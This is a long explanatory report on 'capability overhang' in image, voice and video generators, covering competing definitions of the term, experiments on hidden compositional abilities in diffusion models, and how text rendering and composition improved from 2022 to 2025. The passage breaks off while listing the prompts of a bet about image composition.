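# Capability overhang in synthetic media: what the term means and whether sudden jumps are plausible

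## What "capability overhang" means

A capability overhang is a gap between what an AI system can do and what people have so far got it to do, gained access to, used or prepared for. The phrase came into wide use at the end of 2022 and grew out of "hardware overhang", which concerned computers rather than abilities. Writers have since applied it to several different gaps. The differences matter for synthetic media (software-generated images, voices and video) because the public met several of these technologies abruptly. Sometimes the technology had in fact improved suddenly. At other times a company had held the same ability in its laboratory for months, or the ability had gone unnoticed in a model that people were already using.

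### From hardware to hidden abilities

The older phrase comes from writers on the long-run future of AI. In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, researchers at a nonprofit then called the Singularity Institute, described a scenario in which software for general intelligence is very hard to write and processors keep getting cheaper, so that when the software arrives, a great many machines can already run it. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference entry by a group that works on AI forecasting, gives the clearest definition. A hardware overhang exists if, by the time someone develops the software for powerful AI, there is already enough computing hardware to run many such systems. Many more systems would then probably follow the first one immediately. If the software arrives while the hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a while.

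*Computing Overhang*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this vocabulary developed, emphasizes algorithms instead. It uses the term to mean that a new method can get far more out of existing computers than the old one did. Its example comes from outside AI. In 2010, a US presidential advisory council reported that a benchmark production-planning problem could be solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000. In principle, then, anyone who knew the better algorithms could have achieved most of the gain on an old machine.

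The meaning of "overhang" had shifted further by July 2020, when Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, used it in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* for a period in which people could already build transformative AI but had not realised it. Jones expected GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, to lead to projects 100 times larger within months. Nine months later, nobody had publicised an effort using close to 100 times GPT-3's computing, and Jones called the post "shrill".

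The forum post *Taboo “compute overhang”* complains that researchers use "compute overhang" and "hardware overhang" in several senses without saying which, and recommends defining the term at each use or avoiding it. This advice seems right for "capability overhang" too. When asked what the phrase meant, the author's friends most often answered that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post calls this concept useless because a very small amount of hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so the claim has no meaning until someone specifies the methods. It suggests a standard definition in which an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. This definition concerns training AI systems, whereas the AI Impacts definition concerns running them once they exist. A commenter then listed seven further things he used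 the phrase for, including the chance that small groups far from the leading laboratories make breakthroughs.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, applied the idea to abilities rather than computers in November 2022, in issue 310 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He discussed a list of 137 "emergent" abilities of language models that the researcher Jason Wei had compiled. An ability is emergent in this sense if it is near zero in smaller or less trained models and appears in larger or longer trained ones. Wei's examples included arithmetic, word unscrambling, college medicine and Swahili proverbs. Clark inferred that people knew of these abilities only because somebody had built a test for each of them. Since a language model will accept almost any task and nobody had tested most tasks, he concluded that the models of the time were probably far more capable than anyone thought.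 He called this gap a "capabilities overhang".

The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how large the gap is, since no one can count abilities that no one has looked for. It also conflates emergence with overhang, and either can occur without the other. Emergence is a difference between one model and a larger one, while an overhang in Clark's sense is a difference between what a single model can do and what people know it can do. If researchers test for an ability as soon as it emerges, there is no overhang. An overhang can also form without emergence, when an ability improves smoothly over five generations of models and nobody checks for it.

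Clark had made the underlying point earlier that year with Dario Amodei and other colleagues at Anthropic, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). A model's loss, meaning its average error at predicting the kind of data it trained on, falls predictably as developers add computing power, data and size, but it is much harder to predict what the model will be able to do at a given loss. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Clark applied the term to both GPT-3 and GPT-4 in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything GPT-4 could do, so they didn't know all the ways it could be misused either.

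James Vincent of The Verge brought the phrase to a general readership in December 2022, shortly after the launch of ChatGPT. He used Clark's definition, but most of his examples were of abilities that researchers already knew about and the public had not been able to use. The model behind ChatGPT was not entirely new, and OpenAI had already been selling programmers access to GPT-3. Image generators had been in development for years behind various restrictions, until Midjourney and Stable Diffusion (an image model that anyone could download) opened them to the public. Vincent also argued that a few researchers can never probe a model as thoroughly as the whole internet can. On that view, the two senses are connected, because wider access is itself a way of finding hidden abilities.

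### OpenAI's sense of the term, and the objection

In January 2026 OpenAI used the phrase for a third purpose in two publications. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), a report written largely for governments, defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. *AI for self empowerment* (2026), a short essay, defines it as the gap between what the tools can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them at scale. These definitions differ because a firm could use every feature of a product and still gain little from it.

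The report's main evidence compares customers' use of reasoning tokens, the units of text a model generates while working towards an answer. OpenAI treated the token count as a measure of how deeply people use ChatGPT. Among Plus subscribers, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. The ratio per message was almost three, so much of the sevenfold difference comes from heavy users sending more messages. OpenAI's own employees used, on average, 15 times as many as the typical Plus subscriber. The report also found that 19% of monthly active users on the paid Enterprise plan had never used data analysis, and 12% had never used search.

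OpenAI concedes that this is an imperfect proxy because it does not measure the most the tools can do. That is a major limitation, since the figures compare users with one another rather than comparing their use with what the tools can do, as the definition requires. A heavy user may be using tokens on problems that did not need them, and the median user may already be getting everything their work requires.

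In his February 2026 essay *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans suspects that "capability overhang" (he writes "capability gap") is a way to avoid admitting that ChatGPT lacks product-market fit, meaning that not enough people clearly want it. He notes that 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day, and that only about 5% pay. He doubts that a better model will help someone who cannot think of anything to do with a chatbot this week. The problem may be the blank text box, or a chatbot may be the wrong product for that person however good the model is.

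*OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, an article on the German technology site heise online, makes a related complaint. It points out that OpenAI's recommended cure is more use of OpenAI's products, so the warning also serves as advertising. It also criticises the statistics, because OpenAI cannot see how much a country uses rival models, an Enterprise customer who has never used data analysis may have no data to analyse, and the token counts don't show that heavier use causes higher productivity.

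Based on the published figures, the critics have the stronger case. Low use could mean that people are overlooking something valuable or that they have looked and are not interested. To distinguish these explanations, OpenAI would have to show that light users gain a good deal once someone teaches them the advanced features. The objection does not apply to Clark's sense of the term, however, because demand for chatbots has no bearing on whether a model has abilities that nobody has tested for.

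### How a text-to-image model works

To see how a picture generator can have an ability that its users do not find, it helps to know how developers build one. Many image generators are diffusion models: they produce a picture by removing noise step by step, usually under the guidance of text. (Some newer systems generate a picture piece by piece, much as a language model generates a sentence.)

Training starts from a very large collection of pictures with captions. The training program takes a picture and mixes in random noise, like the static on an old television, according to a simple rule:

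noisy picture = √a × original picture + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a lies between 0 and 1. When a is near 1, the picture is almost clean. At 0.5, picture and noise have equal weights of about 0.71, and near 0 almost only static remains. The program gives a neural network the noisy picture, the value of a and the caption (converted into numbers), and the network estimates the noise. The program then compares this estimate with the noise it added and adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the squared difference. It repeats this for an enormous number of pictures at every level of noise. To estimate the noise in a badly degraded picture of a dog on a beach, the network has to use regularities in how dogs and beaches look, and the caption helps indicate which regularities apply.

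Generation runs the process backwards. The system starts with pure static and the user's prompt, which takes the place of the caption. The network estimates the noise and the system subtracts a portion of it, repeating this, often for a few dozen steps, until a picture is left. Many systems also strengthen the prompt's influence. At each step they compute one estimate with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerate the difference between them. Different starting static gives a different picture for the same prompt, so one bad result is poor evidence that a model cannot do something.

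Prompting does not change a model's weights. It selects among outputs the trained network can already produce, and small changes in wording can select very different ones. Dataversity recounts that early users of public image generators got better-looking pictures by adding "trending on ArtStation" (a portfolio site for professional artists), and that artists ran long trials of how dozens of camera names affected the result. Presumably those words had often accompanied polished work in the training captions. The model could already make the better pictures, but people who typed a plain description did not get them.

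Fine-tuning does change the weights, because it trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data. The model before anyone adapts it or adds tools to it is called the base model. In 2022, Facebook's researchers used a system called CICERO to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. According to Clark, its developers took a language model trained on internet text and fine-tuned it on more than 40,000 games between people. Similarly, an image generator fine-tuned on one illustrator's drawings can produce new drawings in that style.

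This makes the idea of a hidden ability somewhat blurry. If a prompt brings out an ability, the model already had it. If fine-tuning on a few dozen pictures brings it out, the model probably had most of it already, since such a small set cannot teach a network much about anatomy or light. After fine-tuning on a million pictures, it is more natural to say that the developers added the ability. No sharp line separates these cases, so two people can disagree about the size of an overhang just because they allow different amounts of extra training.

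### Four gaps

Clark, Vincent and OpenAI each wrote about a different gap. A fourth is the gap between a technology and the laws and customs that lag behind it. The names below are this report's own, not established terms.

- The elicitation gap is the difference between what a trained model can be made to do and what ordinary prompting gets from it, as with the users who left out "trending on ArtStation" and got plainer pictures.
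- The release gap is the time between a capability existing in a laboratory and the public being able to use it: Google announced a text-to-image model, Imagen, in May 2022 but, according to MIT Technology Review (2022), did not release it at the time.
- The use gap is the difference between what a released system can do and what most of its users do with it, for instance when a ChatGPT subscriber has an image generator in the same window and never opens it.
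- The rule gap is the time between a capability becoming public and laws, platform rules or social habits dealing with it: the art site DeviantArt was promoting a way for artists to tell outside AI developers whether they could train on their work in November 2022, about three months after Stable Diffusion came out.

Of the four, only the elicitation gap concerns how capable a trained model is. A company can close a release gap in an afternoon without changing the model, and the rule gap begins at that point. Hardware overhang is separate from all four, because it describes computers that exist before the software that could make use of them.

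The use gap is probably the least important of these for images. OpenAI found that use of image generation, voice mode and search varies much less between countries than use of tools such as data analysis or its coding agent. In information and creative media, the leading countries sent only 46% more messages per user, while in coding the top country sent more than three times the typical number. OpenAI takes this evenness as a sign of a smaller overhang, but the evidence is weak because users everywhere could be equally far from the limits of an image generator. Still, typing a description and looking at the result is easier than handing over office work.

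### Three things people call a jump

"Jump" needs to be defined as carefully as "overhang", because people use it for a change in the capabilities that training produces, in test results, or in what the public can use. Any of these changes can happen without the others.

A jump in what training produced is a change in the model itself. Researchers at DeepMind and Google, working with a former chess grandmaster, looked for such a jump in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without seeing human games. They examined the network's internal activity on positions from about 100,000 human games at successive stages of its training. According to Clark, the network first learned the value of the pieces, then gained a large amount of basic opening knowledge within a short stretch of training. The case for a real change is stronger because the researchers examined the network's internal activity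 and not only its wins and losses.

A jump in a test score may reflect a change of that kind, or it may come from the test's scoring method. Suppose an image model has to letter a shop sign with a ten-letter name, and its errors on each letter are independent. If it gets each letter right half the time, it gets the whole sign right about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% per letter the figure is 11%, and at 95% it is 60%. Someone who counts only perfect signs will therefore record years of failure followed by sudden success, even though the share of correct letters in the same pictures rose steadily.

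The public gets access to a capability when a company releases it, which may be well after the capability arose. In *Import AI 377*, Clark described Microsoft's VALL-E 2, a system that imitates a voice from a recording as short as three seconds. According to Microsoft, it was the first system of its kind to match human speech. Microsoft published the results but did not release the system. Specialists who followed the research saw VALL-E 2 as another step after the original VALL-E, while someone who first encountered voice cloning of that quality in a consumer app would have missed the earlier progress.

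## An experiment that found hidden abilities in small image models

An elicitation gap is hard to measure in a commercial image generator because outsiders rarely know which pictures it trained on and so can't tell whether a picture is new to it. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, avoided this problem by training very small diffusion models on pictures they had generated themselves. The training data left out a kind of picture that the models could nevertheless make about 2,000 training steps before the normal prompt produced it. In some runs the normal prompt never produced it.

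The paper uses a distinction from cognitive science between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is using it in a particular situation. Someone who speaks two languages but uses only one at work is competent in both, though a colleague who heard them only at work would think they spoke one. Prompting an image model in the normal way measures its performance. Measuring its competence requires other ways of getting the model to produce the picture, and the main doubt about this experiment is whether those ways are fair.

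### Circles in concept space

Each picture was 32 by 32 pixels and showed one circle, red or blue and large or small, at a random position. Park and colleagues trained their models on 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. The prompt was a short list of numbers giving the size and the amounts of red, green and blue, so the models could not fail by misreading English. A separate classifier network, which made no errors on a held-out set of test images, judged the size and colour of each generated circle.

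Concept space is a chart of these judgements, with one axis for each concept. With colour on one axis and size on the other, the four kinds of circle sit at the corners of a square. During training, a model's response to the small-blue prompt traces a path across the square, and the model succeeds if the path reaches the small-blue corner.

How quickly a model gets there depends on what the paper calls concept signal:

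concept signal of zᵢ = |∂G(z) / ∂zᵢ|

Here z is the list of concept values, G is the process that turns the list into a picture, and the formula measures how much the picture changes when one value changes slightly. A red and a blue that lie far apart give a stronger colour signal than two similar shades. The researchers varied the colour contrast and the size difference, and counted the training steps a model needed to reach 80% accuracy on the unseen kind of circle. Models learned a concept faster when its signal was stronger, as expected from the way diffusion models train, because ignoring a concept adds more squared error when the concept changes more pixels.

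When size had the stronger signal, a model asked for small blue circles first drew small red ones, and when colour had the stronger signal, it first drew large blue ones. In both cases it produced the nearest thing in its training data, which the paper calls concept memorization. The model's path then turned sharply towards the small-blue corner. The loss and accuracy curves did not show when this turn happened.

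Park and colleagues could reproduce the shape of the path with a simple equation, in which the point the model is heading for moves from the wrong corner to the right one:

target at time t = wrong corner + (right corner − wrong corner) × 1 / (1 + e^−(t − t₀))

The last factor is close to 0 well before t₀ and close to 1 well after it. The researchers added this switch by hand, so the equation describes the turn but doesn't explain it.

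*Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping team, tried to explain the earlier results using much simpler networks trained only to copy a list of numbers. In a one-layer network, each concept grows as 1 − e^(−at), where a is larger for concepts with a stronger signal or more varied examples. The network therefore learns strong concepts first, but the path of its output doesn't bend. In a two-layer network, the path does bend, because weights that mix the concepts together grow early and move the output towards the right answer more or less by accident. As the network learns the strongest concept, training suppresses these weights, and the output swings back towards a training example before moving to the target. The team then trained new diffusion models on red and blue circles and saw the bend again.

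This is a useful replication of the learning path, but it is not independent, and Yang and colleagues did not repeat the test for hidden abilities. Their theory also suggests that the bend alone is poor evidence that an image model has an ability its prompts cannot reach, because a two-layer network that copies numbers can show a similar bend. Evidence of a hidden ability has to come from asking the model for the picture in different ways.

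### Three ways of asking for a small blue circle

Park and colleagues saved copies of their models, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. They asked each checkpoint for small blue circles by three methods:

- The normal prompt gave the same kind of numbers as in training. In the paper's example, blue is (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) in red, green and blue, which is a rather greyish blue.
- The exaggerated prompt ("overprompting") gave a stronger colour. The researchers tried five blues, from the normal one up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95), and recorded the best result.
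- The intervention left the prompt alone and changed the model's internal state. A module in the model converts the prompt into a longer list of numbers, h. The researchers replaced h with h + α·h_blue − β·h_large, where h_blue and h_large are the parts of h that lie along the directions for "blue" and "large". They tried four values of α, up to 4, and four of β, up to 1.

The researchers repeated this over five training runs with different random starting points. In all five, the exaggerated prompt and the intervention began to work at about 6,000 steps, at the same time as the turn in concept space. The normal prompt reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps in some runs and failed in the others.

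None of the methods worked before that point. Classifier-free guidance, the standard way of strengthening a prompt's influence, also improved the results only after the transition. Park and colleagues therefore divide learning into two stages. The model first acquires the ability to combine "small" and "blue", fairly suddenly. Later, if at all, it learns to connect the normal prompt to that ability. Someone who relied on the normal prompt would date the ability 2,000 steps too late, or conclude that the model didn't have it. However, the sudden change happened within a single training run, which doesn't show that one generation of commercial models will differ sharply from the next. The score also required size and colour to be right together, which can make progress look more abrupt, as with the letters on the shop sign.

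To test the two-stage account, the researchers took the prompt-reading module from the end of training and put it into earlier checkpoints. If the rest of the network could already draw small blue circles and the only problem was reading the prompt, the normal prompt should now work. It did in only some runs, starting at about the same point in training as the exaggerated prompt and the intervention. In the main text, the researchers report that the swap worked where the finished model could answer the normal prompt. This makes sense, because a module that never learned to read the prompt could not help an earlier checkpoint. In the appendix, they claim only that the two parts might have separate roles in some runs.

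I find it hard to fault this test on the grounds of unnatural prompting, because it uses the normal prompt.

The swap test has another weakness, because the late module has been trained for thousands more steps than the early model. A successful swap therefore shows that the image-making part of the early model was ready, but not whether the early model as a whole had the ability.

The gap also appeared when Park and colleagues left information out of the captions. People who caption a photograph of a strawberry rarely mention that it is red, and one image generator shown in the paper drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one. To imitate this, the researchers hid the word "red" in half of the prompts for red triangles, then asked for blue triangles, which were missing from the training data. The exaggerated prompt reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while the normal prompt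 was still failing in three of five runs after 2,000.

### Women with hats

CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs labeled for attributes such as gender, smiling and hats. Park and colleagues held back the pictures of women with hats, trained a model on the other combinations of gender and hat, and asked it for the missing one. In 2 million training steps, the normal prompt never produced women with hats, and the model mostly drew women without them. With the intervention, accuracy rose at around 500,000 steps. The gap between the two methods was still open when training stopped, about 1.5 million steps later.

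In a second test they held back smiling women. The path through concept space turned much as it had for the circles, but the normal prompt had not fully succeeded after 2 million steps. (The Decoder's *Study reveals AI models have hidden capabilities they can't access* credits the intervention with producing smiling women, whereas the paper reports that result for women with hats.)

### Does an intervention reveal an ability or supply it?

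The researchers knew which picture they wanted when they chose what to add to the model's internal state, and they tried several strengths. Trying several settings is enough to favour the alternative methods. For example, one of the five blues was the normal prompt, so the best of the five could not score below it except through random variation. Part of the gain may also have a simpler explanation. If a model produces a colour between red and blue when given a moderate blue, a more extreme blue could shift the result far enough for the classifier to accept it.

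Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) raise a more general problem in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Interventions often put a network into an internal state that no ordinary input would produce. For example, if the natural states fill a disc of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of its rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues found that three common types of intervention moved real networks outside their natural range. Some of these departures are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others activate "hidden pathways" that play no part in normal operation, and these can produce the behaviour the experimenter hoped to see.

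They did not examine Park's models, but adding as much as four times the blue component could well take a model outside its natural range. That would be a serious problem for a claim about how the model combines size and colour without intervention, but it matters less for the claim that the trained weights can produce a small blue circle given some suitable input. Park and colleagues define a capability in this looser way, regardless of the prompting method.

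A definition that loose needs a control, since a search with enough freedom might force almost anything out of a network. The failures before 6,000 steps are the best control in the paper. If the intervention itself contained the missing ability, its success should not have depended so consistently on how long the model had trained, so something in the weights must have changed. The intervention also supplied very little: more "blue", less "large", and two settings for how much. For the circles, it therefore seems to have revealed an ability rather than supplied one, although the model needed help that an ordinary user would not know how to give. The case is somewhat weaker for CelebA, where the normal prompt never caught up with the intervention and so never confirmed its result.

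A better test may now be possible. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares the usual method, which moves a network's internal state in a straight line, with one that follows the curved surface where its natural states lie. If small blue circles still appeared early under the second method, the objection about unnatural states would be much weaker.

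### Replications and larger models

Park and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from synthetic data and that the concepts they studied are simple, while real concepts often form hierarchies or describe relations between objects. They did not test for statistical significance, saying that most of their conclusions were qualitative. They present their claim about generative models in general as a hypothesis.

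Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) ran the closest independent check in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*. They trained models on pictures of two overlapping shapes and made some concepts rare, left others out of the captions, or always paired one concept with another. They then compared prompting with steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state without changing its weights. Steering often worked where prompting failed. When they removed every picture with a square in front, leaving squares only at the back, prompts could not produce that arrangement, but one form of steering did so more than half the time. Both methods got sharply worse once a concept appeared in less than about 1% of the training pictures.

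This supports the existence of an elicitation gap, but it is weaker evidence that the model already had the ability. Park's intervention had only two adjustable strengths. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues added a steering list of 5,120 numbers to the prompt and tuned it on pictures of what they wanted the model to produce. A list that long can give the model a lot of information, though evidently not everything it needed. When the training captions named fewer than two of the four concepts, average accuracy stayed below 30% even with steering. The study varied the training data but not the length of training, so it does not test Park's claim about timing.

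The evidence from larger models is mixed. Park and colleagues found that exaggerated prompts could improve unusual combinations in Stable Diffusion v1.4, which they describe as a proof of concept. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion v1.5 using 200 example pictures for each concept. Steering worked well for laboratory beakers, which the model often failed to draw without it. It did little for people walking left, and some figures turned right, although none did in the example pictures. For black-and-white rainbows, steering sometimes produced a grey arc, sometimes removed the rainbow, and sometimes produced a pattern like woodgrain.

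*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) describes a way to recover unseen combinations of concepts from a pretrained diffusion model by using the model's own learned estimates to guide generation. Its results support the view that such models encode combinations that were absent from their training data. However, the method assumes that the model has already learned each concept in the combination, so it provides little evidence about wholly new concepts.

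*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) finds that the number of different combinations in the training data matters more than the number of pictures. In one set of experiments, its models were trained on varying shares of the 32 possible pairings of four shapes and eight colours. Park's circle models were trained on three of the four possible combinations, an unusually large share. A commercial generator handles thousands of concepts and can be trained on only a tiny fraction of their combinations, so hidden abilities may form less readily there than in the circle models.

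## Spelling and composition in generated images, 2022 to 2025

In 2022, image generators could draw a convincing fox or astronaut, but they garbled the lettering on signs and mixed up the attributes of different objects. A request for an astronaut holding a fox in lipstick might produce an astronaut in lipstick. In 2025, ChatGPT drew the fox in lipstick correctly on the first attempt.

Progress looked sudden largely because of how people scored the images and when models were released. Spelling is a partial exception, because researchers found an easy change to the models that removed most of the errors at once.

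### One prompt at four sizes

Google's Parti gives the most direct view of what happens as an image generator grows. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes versions with 350 million, 750 million, 3 billion and 20 billion parameters (weights), all trained on the same data. Unlike a diffusion model, Parti builds a picture piece by piece, from 1,024 image tokens. It made 16 pictures for each prompt, and a second model chose the one that best matched the prompt.

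One prompt was for a green sign at the edge of the Grand Canyon with the words "Very Deep Learning". The 20-billion-parameter model rendered the words accurately, but the 3-billion-parameter model did not. Another prompt was for a blue Porsche 356. The 3-billion-parameter model drew a clean-looking car that never existed, apparently a mixture of several 1960s sports cars, and only the largest model drew the right car. Seen side by side, the pictures suggest that some abilities appear suddenly somewhere between 3 and 20 billion parameters.

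The numerical scores changed more gradually. FID, which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs (lower is better), fell from 14.10 to 10.71, 8.10 and 7.23 as the model grew. The first two steps each reduced it by about 24%, and the last by 11%, even though the last was the largest increase in size. But this test used captions of everyday scenes, so it would barely reflect an improvement in lettering. When people compared the two largest models on harder prompts, they judged that the 20-billion model matched the prompt better 62.7% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. Writing and symbols were among the areas where it improved most.

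Four model sizes are too few to settle whether the ability to render text appeared suddenly. None of the models had between 3 and 20 billion parameters, so a steady improvement over that range would look the same as a jump. Yu and colleagues also report that the largest model often got a few characters wrong even with simple prompts, and more as the scene became complicated.

Its composition was similarly uneven. It could reliably draw up to seven objects of one kind, but when it was asked for ten red apples, its eight best pictures contained 8, 10, 9, 9, 9, 8, 11 and 6. It almost always failed when a prompt gave separate counts for two kinds of object, such as two baseballs and three tennis balls, and it sometimes made the baseballs yellow. It also had trouble putting a horse on top of an astronaut. The researchers had to avoid the word "riding" and ask for a horse sitting on the astronaut's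 shoulders, and most of the results still contained errors.

### Models that could not see letters

Later in 2022, another Google team found that one cause of the misspellings was the text encoder, the language model that turns a prompt into numbers for the rest of the image generator. Most encoders first replace each common word with a single reference number, which carries no information about the word's letters. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (Liu, Garrette and colleagues, 2022) calls such encoders character-blind. Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2, Imagen and Parti all used them.

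The team first tested encoders without pictures, by asking them to spell words. The largest version of T5, the encoder in Imagen, correctly spelled 66% of the most common English words. It did slightly better on somewhat rarer words, the reverse of the usual pattern in language models. This is because T5 splits rarer words into several pieces, which reveal a little about the spelling, while 87% of the most common words are a single piece. ByT5, a related model that reads text byte by byte, correctly spelled between 95% and 98% of the common words at every size.

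A character-blind model can still learn spelling indirectly, perhaps from pronunciation guides, typing errors and alphabetical lists on the web. PaLM, a much larger language model, spelled 69% of the rarest words correctly at 8 billion parameters, 97% at 62 billion and 99% at 540 billion. Liu and colleagues call this "the spelling miracle" and say that it requires more than 100 billion parameters, but that threshold depends on the accuracy required, since the 62-billion-parameter model already reached 97%.

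They then trained image generators that differed only in their text encoder, and had each make four pictures of a sign for each of 500 words. Text-recognition software scored the signs, with no credit for partly correct words. The character-aware generators, whose encoders had access to the letters in each word, beat the character-blind ones by at least 25 percentage points on the most common words and 30 on the rarest. Overall, the paper reports that accuracy rose from 75% to 94% on common words and from 47% to 83% on rare ones. These figures probably understate the gain, because the software misread correct signs more often when they came from the character-aware models.

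Replacing T5 entirely with ByT5 improved spelling but made the generators worse at following other parts of the prompt. Adding a small ByT5 model alongside T5 also improved spelling, avoided most of this loss, and enlarged the encoder by only 4.8%. So the image models of 2022 could have spelled much better with a component that already existed. This resembles the algorithmic kind of overhang, in which a better method gets far more from the same hardware. It isn't an elicitation gap, since no prompt could have supplied the missing letters to an already trained model. It also differs from emergence through size, because the improvement came from a change of design.

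The letter-aware generators still occasionally dropped, repeated or merged letters, and every model in the study did poorly on longer text. The team concluded that fixing these problems would require changes to the component that draws the image.

### The dispute over emergence

The spelling results are part of a wider debate about whether AI abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argue in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that some do, and that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extending the trend, because smaller models show no sign of them. On an arithmetic test, for example, GPT-3's scores stayed near zero through several tenfold increases in training computation, then rose sharply. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* reached a compatible conclusion a few months earlier.

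In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied with a paper asking whether emergent abilities are a mirage. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) write in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that the paper found that, for some of these abilities, the jump becomes steady improvement when scoring gives partial credit. They add that other studies have questioned how general this finding is.

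Krakauer and colleagues mention an example that shows how much the choice of score can matter. On three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If we assume for simplicity that each answer has three digits and that errors on them are independent, the accuracy on each digit would be about 22%, 43% and 93%. For the same models, the gain per doubling in size then rises from roughly 6 percentage points to 19 when whole answers are scored, but falls from about 19 to 13 when single digits are scored.

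Wei and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They accepted that marking only the complete answer could make small improvements look like emergence, but called this at best an incomplete explanation, because similar jumps occur on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single choice. However, multiple-choice tests also have a threshold. A model gets no credit until it ranks the right answer above all the wrong ones, so its estimate of the right answer can improve for a long time without affecting the score. The paper's own data fit this account, since on six tasks a graded measure of error improved among small models whose accuracy remained near chance.

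This doesn't refute their claim about prediction, because they could not tell from the improving graded measure at what model size accuracy would rise sharply. To forecast that, a researcher needs to know which graded measure matters and how it relates to success on the task. Nobody knows either for many abilities, though both are fairly simple for a word on a sign.

### What one wrong letter costs

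If letter errors are independent, as in the earlier shop-sign example, the chance of spelling a ten-letter word correctly is p¹⁰, where p is the accuracy per letter. The table extends that example to a longer sign and to a user who generates ten pictures and keeps the best.

| Accuracy per letter | Ten-letter word correct | At least one correct in ten pictures | Thirty-letter sign correct |
|---|---|---|---|
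| 80% | 11% | 68% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 99% | 4% |
| 95% | 60% | over 99.9% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | over 99.9% | 74% |

Steady progress per letter can produce a steep rise in perfectly spelled words, and that jump is real for the people using the program. A baker can't put up a sign with nine correct letters out of ten, so the whole-word score measures what she can do with the program. If she gave up on it when it got 80% of letters right and came back when it got 99% right, she would correctly notice a change. The smooth per-letter curve is the better guide to how the technology is developing, but the point at which whole words become reliable is a better guide to when it will start to affect people.

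Per-letter accuracy can also mislead, by making a large improvement look small. If the rare words in the test by Liu and colleagues were all ten letters long, the rise from 47% to 83% would correspond to a per-letter rise from about 93% to 98%. The improved models would have made about a quarter as many letter errors, although the gain is only five points. Researchers can choose a measure selectively to show steady progress, just as they can to show a jump.

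The assumption of independent errors is also only partly true. The character-blind models often misspelled the same word every time. For at least 10% of the most common words, all four pictures were misspelled, and the largest of these models never spelled "stomach" correctly. The letter-aware models made no such consistent errors on common words, and their mistakes were scattered. Generating more pictures helps with scattered mistakes, as the table's third column suggests, but it does little when the model doesn't have the spelling. For those words, users could get a correct picture by trying repeatedly only after the encoder was changed.

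### Several skills at once

The same arithmetic applies to composition. A picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder is correct only if the woman, the library, the raven and the raven's position are all right. In 2023, Maya Okawa, one of the researchers behind the small-blue-circle experiment, and her colleagues used synthetic pictures to argue that success on a combination behaves like a product of the separate skills it needs. If so, the score for the combination stays low until all the skills are fairly good, then rises quickly.

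If a scene has five requirements and a model meets each of them half the time, it gets the whole scene right in 3% of its pictures. At 80% each, this rises to 33%, and at 90% to 59%. As with spelling, this calculation assumes that the requirements are independent, and real ones may not be. A model trained on many pictures of bells on collars and almost none of bells on tails will fail to put the bell on the tail far more often than it will fail to draw a bell.

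Evidence from full-sized image models fits a mixture of smooth and staged progress. Patrick Esser and colleagues reported in their 2024 paper on Stable Diffusion 3 that error fell smoothly as the models grew and trained for longer, and that lower error went with better results on prompt-following tests and in human ratings. In ByteDance's BAGEL (2025), which both interprets and generates images, basic interpretation and generation matured first during training, then ordinary editing, and last editing that requires some reasoning about the request. These findings are compatible, because a task that needs many skills at once will reach a given score later than one that needs few, even if every skill improves steadily. That would produce stages without a jump in any single skill, though the published curves alone can't show that this explains the order in BAGEL.

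### A three-year bet

A $100 bet between the blogger Scott Alexander and a commenter called Vitor produced an unusually long informal record of how well image generators handle composition. In June 2022, Alexander wrote that composition problems would probably go away with a few months of research. Vitor disagreed because he thought the failures showed that the generators lacked an internal model of the world, and that solving them properly might be as hard as building human-level AI.

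Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), a post on Alexander's blog, gives the terms. On June 1, 2025, they would give five prompts to the best available generator and make ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if, on at least three prompts, at least one of the ten was correct in every detail. If they disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide. The prompts, paraphrased, asked for:

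- a stained-glass scene of a woman in a library, where the raven on her shoulder is carrying a key in its beak
- a factory scene in oils, in which a man looks at a cat in a top hat
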